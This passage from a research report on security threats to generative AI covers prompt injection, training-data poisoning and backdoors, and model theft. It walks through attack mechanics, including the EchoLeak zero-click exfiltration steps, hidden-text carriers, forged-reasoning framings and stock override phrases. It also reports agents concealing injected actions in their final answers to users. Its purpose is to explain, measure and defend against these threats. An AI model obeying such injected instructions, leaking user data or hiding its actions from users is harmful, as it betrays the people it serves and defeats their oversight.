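# Security threats specific to generative AI systems: prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft

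## What do these attacks target, and how do they differ from one another?

Prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft are three classes of attack on generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images on request. Attackers of ordinary software mostly look for a mistake in the code. A generative system's behaviour also depends on the data it learned from and the text it receives while in use, so an attacker who can write some of that data or text can change the behaviour without finding a mistake in the code. A rival who collects enough of the system's answers can also train an imitation of it.

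### From collected text to a working agent

Most text systems are built around a large language model ("model" for short), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. By predicting one token after another, the model can write, answer questions and issue commands to other software. Developers build the model in stages, and each stage makes different attacks possible.

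An attack can begin as early as the collection of training data. The largest models need more text than anyone could check, so developers scrape it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what they serve. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Sometimes the aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

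Pretraining on this general text teaches the model to continue any text, but this alone does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, selected datasets, such as sample answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. Attackers can poison this data too, because developers may collect it from many contributors.

Training a model produces a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer and retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Theft threatens developers who keep their weights private, and it can happen in two ways. A thief can copy the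 weight files from storage, or a customer can send the API many requests and train another model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a normal method that becomes disputed when the other model's owner forbids it.

Once the model is in use, it receives all its input for an answer as a single sequence of tokens, the context window. This contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any outside text the application adds. Much of that outside text comes from retrieval, in which the application looks up documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the context window. Data and instructions have no separate channels. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness with the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a prompt injection,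 the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

Attacks can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, where it is connected to tools such as email, a browser or a code runner, so that its output causes actions. An agent works in a loop in which the model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, ordinary software runs the tool, the result goes into the context window, and the model produces the next step. Each result can contain text that a stranger wrote.

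| Class | Where it enters | What the attacker must control | What is lost | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | During use | Some text that reaches the context window, such as a web page, an email or a message to the model | Control of the model's behaviour in that task; secrets within the model's reach | Usually the user; also the company that runs the application |
| Data poisoning | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Some of the training data | Control of behaviour in every copy of the trained model, sometimes only when a trigger appears | Everyone who relies on the model, and its developer |
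| Model theft | After training | An account on the API, or access to the place where the weights are stored | The model itself, or a working imitation of it | The developer; also the public, if the thief strips out the safeguards |

The effects also last for different lengths of time. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, a survey of 128 studies, separate backdoors from injections partly because a backdoor goes in during training and persists, while an injection works on a finished model through the input the attacker supplies at the time. But if an agent saves an injected instruction in its long-term notes, the instruction can act again in every later session that draws on them, as the software-security vendor Invicti points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

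### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the techniques do overlap, but they differ most clearly in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden question in a role-play. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile text arrives in outside content, and the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger, and the assistant forwards them. The user may never see the instruction.

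Jailbreaking and prompt injection call for different countermeasures. A company can ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but banning the victim of an injection does not stop the attacker. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also helps less against injection, because the requested action may be ordinarily acceptable. Forwarding an email, for example, is harmful in this case only because the wrong person asked for it.

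Direct prompt injection lies between the two. Users type instructions meant to override those of the application's developer, say to make a customer-service bot reveal its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues group it with jailbreaking because the attacker is the primary user in both cases. Geng and colleagues instead separate them by result, with a jailbreak getting past safety training and an injection replacing the task. The widest definition comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation whose *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks the risks of software built on large language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, this definition covers any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.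 It therefore includes jailbreaks and inputs that change the behaviour by accident, so counts of prompt injections can differ widely in what they include, depending on the definition used.

Official lists also include attacks outside the three main classes. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to repeat text it memorised; Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving the model a single opening sentence to continue. An attacker can also overload a service, or run up its owner's bill, with requests that cost almost nothing to send but a lot to answer. A criminal with stolen credentials can do the same through someone else's account. The discussion below covers these attacks only where they overlap with injection, poisoning or theft.

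### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence on these attacks comes as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal. The same percentage can describe a nearly harmless weakness or a serious one, depending on how the testers measured it.

Tests of these attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights. In a black-box test, the attacker has little beyond the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box tests lie in between. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares a white-box method, GCG, with a black-box method, TAP, on the same agents. GCG uses the weights to calculate which changes to the attack text would make the desired output more likely. TAP uses a second model to propose and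 refine wordings. Keeping weights private does not entirely remove the white-box threat, because attack texts developed on a model with public weights sometimes also work on a closed one.

Whether the attacker could react to the defence matters even more. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended system behaves. Stopping every static attack in a collection shows only that a defence stops those texts, and a real attacker who fails will try a different one. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, and observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone devises an attack the designers had not foreseen.

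Attack success rates also differ in their denominator. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, divides successful attacks by the total number of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines an attempt as the single model response that follows the injected text, but reports the share of scenarios in which the attack did not fail. Suppose that testers try an attack ten times in each of 100 scenarios, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%, but the rate per scenario could be anywhere from 10%, if all the successes fall in the same ten scenarios, to 100%, if each scenario has one.

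Repetition alone can make a weak attack look strong. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if $p$ is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for 392 attempts and get 98%. They chose 392 because a published comparison gave a newer jailbreaking method that many responses to choose from for each request, but gave an older method only one. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the model Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaking technique, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of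 the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per attempt suits an attacker who gets one chance, such as the sender of an email that an assistant will process once, while the rate per scenario suits an attacker who can keep trying. It is misleading to compare one rate with the other, or to give the rate per scenario without the number of tries.

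How success is judged can change a result more than any of these factors. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the response answered the request. Of 50 responses they checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Success is easier to judge in tests on agents, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. In the test with agent swarms, an attempt counts as a success only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs.

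Even then, the model may meet the attacker's goal by chance. *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore also measures how often this happens with no injected text, which in one paper-review test was 3% of the time. Selection can also distort success rates. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the success rate per submission is probably well above the rate per try. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, an attack program by the testing firm Gray Swan, but warns that comparisons between different developers' models call for caution because Shade was developed against Anthropic's Claude models.

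### How NIST and OWASP sort the threats

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities, without ranking anything by importance. It lists four goals: disrupting a service (availability), making it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy) and getting around limits on its use (misuse). The four capabilities are control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of outside resources that the model will read, and control of the model's parameters. Prompt injection appears under all four goals. Copying a model through queries counts as a privacy breach because the taxonomy treats information about the model itself as private. Someone who steals weight files from a server needs none of the four capabilities, so that kind of theft falls largely outside the taxonomy.

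OWASP's list, whose current edition dates from August 2026, is a ranking, made for people who build applications. Invicti gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or independence than the task requires
4. supply chain
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context, such as the system prompt
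9. weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval
10. careless handling of the model's output

Several of these need no attacker. For example, a model can misinform people unaided. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped the separate entry for model theft. The cloning of models now comes under unbounded consumption, along with overloading and runaway costs.

The order of this list rests three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A high rank therefore does not measure how often an attack occurs. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to the effort teams put into defending against injection, which means fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count cannot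 confirm it, because the number would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims failed to notice or report it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it came seventh overall because the vote counted for more.

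## How does prompt injection work?

A model receives trusted instructions and strangers' text in the same context window, and only its training makes it more likely to obey the trusted instructions than any in the strangers' text. Prompt injection exploits the cases in which that training fails. The steps are easiest to follow in an agent that reads email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public contest that used this setting in one scenario.

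### One request, step by step

A user asks an email agent to summarise the new messages. Once the agent has fetched them with its mail tool, the context window holds, in this order:

| Part of the context window | Who wrote it | What it contains | Authority it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | The agent's job, its tools, and a rule against obeying instructions found in emails | Sets the rules for everything below |
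| Request | The user | A request to summarise new mail | Directs the agent within those rules |
| Tool call | The model | The name of the mail tool and its inputs | A record of the agent's own step |
| Tool result, first message | A business partner | A reminder that a contract is due | None: material to summarise |
| Tool result, second message | A stranger | An advertisement, with an instruction to mark the reminder as read and leave it out of the summary | None: material to summarise |

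Special markers in the token sequence show where each part begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model can use them as evidence of who wrote what, but they do not limit how the text after them can affect its output. Normally the most likely continuation is a summary. But if the stranger's instruction makes a call to the mark-as-read tool more likely than a summary, the model outputs that call, and the software runs it because it looks exactly like a call made on the user's behalf.

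In an operating system, separate code checks whether a program has permission to open a file, and nothing written in the file can change the result. There is no such check between the parts of a model's context window. Developers instead train models to rank the system prompt above the user's request and the user's request above tool results, an ordering they call an instruction hierarchy. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions from a third party, but the model may still do so.

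This failure can happen without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client running on the model Phi-3-medium. The model was instructed to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The request was plainly meant for a person, but the model sent the confirmation itself.

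Zverev and colleagues also define what it would mean for a model to keep instructions and data apart. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra instruction $x$, the probe. The separation score is

$$\operatorname{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions of possible answers differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tasks, data and probes. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would give the same answers wherever the probe stood, and would score zero. A model that never obeyed anything in its data would score high, because moving the probe would change its answers.

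Nobody can compare every possible answer, so the researchers check for a single word that should appear only if the model answers the probe. In one test, the task is to judge whether a passage of business news is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called, so the word is "murder". Among the cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the practical score is the share in which it disappears when the probe moves into the data. Across 9,160 such tests, none of the models scored high. Better prompts and further training either made little difference or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, but the definition still applies, and under it, separation is a matter of degree.

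### Why the markers are not enough

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to find out why they fail to follow the role markers. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text between the markers for each role, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers left.

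Next, the researchers took real users' messages from 200 conversations and relabelled them as tool results, which is roughly what an attacker does by hiding a user-like command in a web page. If the model had relied on the markers, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, on four models, it gave a probability of 76% to 88% that they came from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. This suggests that sounding like a user's message has much the same effect inside the model as being marked as one.

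Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The researchers wrapped the command in 212 different framings, some of which only stated that the user had written it. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the classifier identified the command as the user's. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

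Ye and colleagues also tried adding forged reasoning that imitated the notes a model writes for itself before answering. In another test of agents, a plain injected command succeeded in 26% of attempts on one model and 0% to 2% on the others. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. When the researchers tried the technique on harmful requests in a chat, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When they reworded the forged notes to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

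These experiments are good evidence that models infer who is speaking partly from style. It is harder to establish that this inference causes prompt injection, because the researchers changed the wording of the attacks rather than directly changing the models' internal activity. Some other effect of the wording could have raised both the classifier's score and the success rate, although the score still predicted success among framings that all claimed to come from the user. The classifier work covers only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

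If Ye and colleagues are right, a model may refuse an injected command because it recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload secrets, without recognising that the text came from a web page. A new kind of request could therefore succeed.

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a silly phrase, and the model printed the phrase. Adding a warning that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed.

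People soon tried prompt injection on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to respond to posts about remote work. They made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. As an early defence, Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer found a way around it. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks, but someone wrote an injection that also included instructions for the detector. Four days after the post that named the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

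*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished two aims: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which extracts the application's hidden instructions. In the early demonstrations, the attacker typed into the application. Greshake and colleagues (2023) then showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules when it read the page. This method, called indirect injection, allowed a stranger with no account on the system to attack it.

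### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which begins in the same way. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by adding the name typed into a form to the start of a database command. An attacker can type characters that end the name early and begin a new command, such as one that deletes the customer table. The database runs both commands because it received them as one string.

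Databases prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends a fixed command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so it doesn't run a deletion command entered as a name. In 2022 Willison hoped that models might get something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such inputs, yet injections placed in the data input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how large language models were built.

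In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a database processes commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Marking the data, training the model to prefer instructions and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. In his view, the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for a complete fix, or to think they have bought one.

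David C prefers to compare a model with a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should limit the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

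It is unclear whether this difference is permanent. David C says prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Zverev and colleagues are more hopeful, because engineers found ways to keep data from running as commands in databases and in memory. They hope a formal measure will help bring similar progress in models. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a different design or training method could give models a clean internal boundary between roles. None of this work provides a guarantee like that of a parameterised query, which holds for every possible input. Training can make failures rare, but attackers choose their wording deliberately and need to find only one that works.

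The comparison also leaves out that users often want outside text to affect what an agent does, as when they ask it to follow a software project's installation guide or answer the questions in an email. A customer's name, by contrast, never needs to change a database command. An agent that ignored everything in the data that looks like an instruction would be safer, but it couldn't do such tasks.

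### How an obeyed instruction becomes data theft

A chatbot that obeys a stranger and prints a silly phrase has done little harm. The damage depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent has access to private data, such as emails, files or passwords.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered.
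- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

An agent that meets all three conditions can read the attacker's instruction, look up the private data and send it away. The means of sending can be easy to overlook. The last part of a web address can carry information, so an attacker who runs a web server can receive a secret when software loads an image from that server using an address that contains the secret. A link to such an address also works if the user clicks it.

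Users can combine the conditions without noticing, particularly when they connect several tools to one agent, but a single tool may be enough. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent read comments that anyone could post, open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this kind of flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. After such a fix, the model may still follow the injected instruction, but the attacker no longer receives any data. Some agent designs remove one of the conditions for the attack from the start.

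The three conditions describe theft, but injections can also do other kinds of harm. The instruction to hide a contract deadline sends nothing to the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes contestants who tried to make agents insert a security hole into a program or open a garage door, which also sends nothing to the attacker. These attacks require only that the agent reads untrusted text and has a tool that can do damage.

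### EchoLeak

All three conditions came together in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could make it leak company data by sending one email. The flaw, which Aim Labs called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in these general steps:

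1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence and contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and puts both in its context window.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot adds an image to its answer and writes sensitive information from the context window into the image's web address.
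4. The employee's application loads the image automatically, which delivers the information to the attacker's server.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, only use Copilot as usual. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the context window, including the chat history and the documents that Copilot had fetched. Such a leak is serious, but it does not automatically give the attacker access to every file in the company.

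Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, and the attack got past each. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The application loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request. Gruss of Aim Security, the company behind Aim Labs, attributed the failure to the unpredictability of AI and the number of places to attack, and called for a fundamental redesign of agents (Fortune, 2025). His company sells protection for AI systems, but these failures support his point that the defences were hard to get right.

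Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Labs published the findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure found no exploitation in the wild, and Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Both reports rely on Microsoft's word. EchoLeak is a working demonstration of an attack on a widely used product, with no known victims.

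Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, points out that a dozen products had flaws of the same general kind before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection turned into concrete data theft in a live product, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or greatly limited which data an attacker could extract, whereas EchoLeak had neither limitation.

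### Where the instructions can hide

Email is only one carrier. Anything that an agent reads and an outsider can write may hold an injected instruction:

- Web pages and documents can contain text too small or faint for a person to notice. The security firm PromptArmor placed an instruction in one-pixel type in an online programming guide, and in its demonstration Google's Antigravity coding tool collected credentials and sent them out, as Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recounts. A job applicant could hide text in a CV in the same way.
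- Images can carry words that a model reads. An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots, so an advertisement at the side of a page can reach it.
- Code repositories include comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, any of which an outside contributor may be able to write.
- Calendar entries can come from strangers who send invitations. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nassi and colleagues (2025) in which an invitation let attackers locate a person, take data and turn on a boiler.
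- Tool results often include text from the public, such as a product review in the data that a shopping tool returns.

An agent's saved memories and the descriptions of its tools can carry instructions too.

Hidden text works because a person sees the page as displayed, while software that extracts the words for a model may pass on every word, whatever its size or colour. Even visible text can escape notice, because users usually ask an agent for a summary so that they don't have to read the page themselves.

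### Why the final answer may look normal

The user of an agent usually reads little beyond its final answer. The model that took the actions also writes that answer, from the same context window, so an injected instruction can affect what the agent reports as well as what it does. In the email scenario, the agent marks the contract reminder as read and gives a plausible summary of the other messages. The EchoLeak email likewise contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

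*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest that tested whether agents obeyed an injection separately from whether they concealed it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second model judged whether its final answer kept the attack hidden. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer also passed the second model's check about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates do not measure how often an ordinary injection would go unnoticed, because contestants were deliberately trying to hide their attacks and some scenarios also required the answer to mislead the user in other ways.

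A careful user could look beyond the answer to the record that most agents keep of the tools they used, where a call that marked an email as read would appear. But a long task can produce a record too long and complicated for a person to check in practice. Even a user who finds the harmful action there may take it for part of the job, because it can closely resemble the work they requested. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, but developers of the leading models typically do not show users the raw version.

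## How common is prompt injection, and what harm has it done?

Instructions planted on web pages are much easier to count than victims, because a model may never read a planted instruction or may not follow it. Most counts come from the public web, because researchers can search web pages but not other people's email.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. This half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

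They collected phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in synonyms, and an automated search for these found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups and the remaining unclear ones individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a machine and did not merely quote or discuss one. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one address in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

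The host figure is more useful when a site's owner has put the same text on every page, and the page figure is more useful for a job board, where many people post separate adverts.

The reviewers made an exception for HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page. They accepted every match in a header, reasoning that such a phrase has no ordinary purpose there. Headers carried at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections. A match in a header is good evidence that someone meant to address a machine, but a model won't receive the headers if its agent passes on only the text of the page.

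Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% came from comments and similar posts by visitors. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones.

### What the instructions ask for

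To study why people plant injections, Khodayari and colleagues added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found these pages by searching for the same kinds of phrases, so the extra pages can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, and half of those hosts carry the same instruction, to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. An injection can have more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

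| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
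| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like self-defence by website owners who don't want AI companies to collect their work. One page, for instance, contained both the order to return random numbers and a declaration that anyone who trained a model on the site would forfeit their intellectual property. The researchers think these injections occur mainly in the conflict between content owners and automated collectors.

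Few of the instructions were attempts to make an agent act against its user. Of the 13 aimed at data theft, nine were requests for the system prompt and four for secrets such as API keys. Another 157 were counted as disruption, including a command to delete a database, and 48 were meant to get a job candidate past an automated screening system.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then drew 100 different injections from their collection, along with a page containing each one, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the server's complete raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 trials to see whether the model had followed the injection.

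The models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Fifty of the 81 came from the three smallest models, which have at most 8 billion parameters. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them in five of their 800 trials. In six trials, a model warned that the page contained an injection but followed it anyway.

The rate also varied by format. On plain text it was 3.9% across all models and 8% for the small ones. It was 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues think that a page's structure helps a model detect hidden text, and that converting the page to plain text makes the hidden text look like part of the article.

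Some of the low rates are due to failed trials, in which the model gave no usable answer and so could not obey the injection. HTML and raw responses are long and overflowed some models' context windows, so 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in an error. Snapshots are a fairer comparison with plain text because only 3.5% of snapshot trials failed. However, the conversion to snapshots or plain text may have removed some of the hidden instructions, in which case the rates understate how often models obey the injections they receive.

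All of these attacks were static, and the models had no tools. The test therefore measures how a model handles the instructions now found on the web when summarizing. An agent with access to a mailbox or a payment card might behave better or worse, and an attacker who targeted a particular agent would be more likely to succeed than someone who left a generic message for all scrapers.

### What a phrase search misses

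A search for known phrases finds only the injections that contain them. A message like the EchoLeak email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence, might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The search could also miss injections in other languages, and it could not find any inside images.

Attackers can disguise even a familiar phrase. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page with invisible characters between letters and some Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic ones that look the same. A model may still understand the text, but a program searching for the exact phrase will miss it. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and send a harmless page to all others, including Common Crawl.

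Common Crawl contains no private email or company documents and very little from behind a login, which is where an agent may find both a stranger's instruction and something worth stealing. One host in 87,000 is therefore a minimum for explicit, written injections on public websites, and nobody can use it to calculate a user's chance of encountering an attack. The search is also more likely to find crude attacks, because skilled attackers have the most reason to avoid well-known phrases.

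### What security companies have seen

Google published a similar search in April 2026, using monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages. The company searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage was out of place, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

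Google found only a few simple attempts at data theft. It saw no significant number of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. Khodayari and colleagues similarly found 13 theft attempts in their study. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups searched the same archive with the same kind of phrase list.

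In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten injections it had found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that included a payment link, a sum of $5,000 and every step needed to send the money. Forcepoint's researcher, Mayur Sewani, took this level of detail as a sign that the injection was meant for immediate use. The instructions are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that any agent sent the money.

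Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did suspect organised tools, because the same wording appeared on several domains. Repeated wording is weak evidence for this, since people may copy a popular phrase from one another. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, including many by site owners who only wanted to deter scrapers.

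Unit 42 had given a more alarming account in March. It described 12 cases and wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising injection. It reported that 28.6% of the injections in its data were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but it did not publish the totals behind these percentages. It also rates severity by the intended effect, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever visits the page. Google found similar commands to delete a user's files and thought them unlikely to succeed.

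Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and the security company Zscaler, which reported two campaigns in July, sell protection against such attacks and benefit when customers worry about them. Google sells AI models as well as security, so it has reason to present the threat as serious and its own products as ready for it. These interests give readers more reason to doubt the companies' forecasts than the individual cases. Other researchers could check several of those cases because Unit 42 and Zscaler published the web addresses.

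We also can't add the companies' cases together, because some overlap. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the same running-shoe website, and Forcepoint's $5,000 payment instruction closely resembles one of Unit 42's cases.

### Percentages without a base

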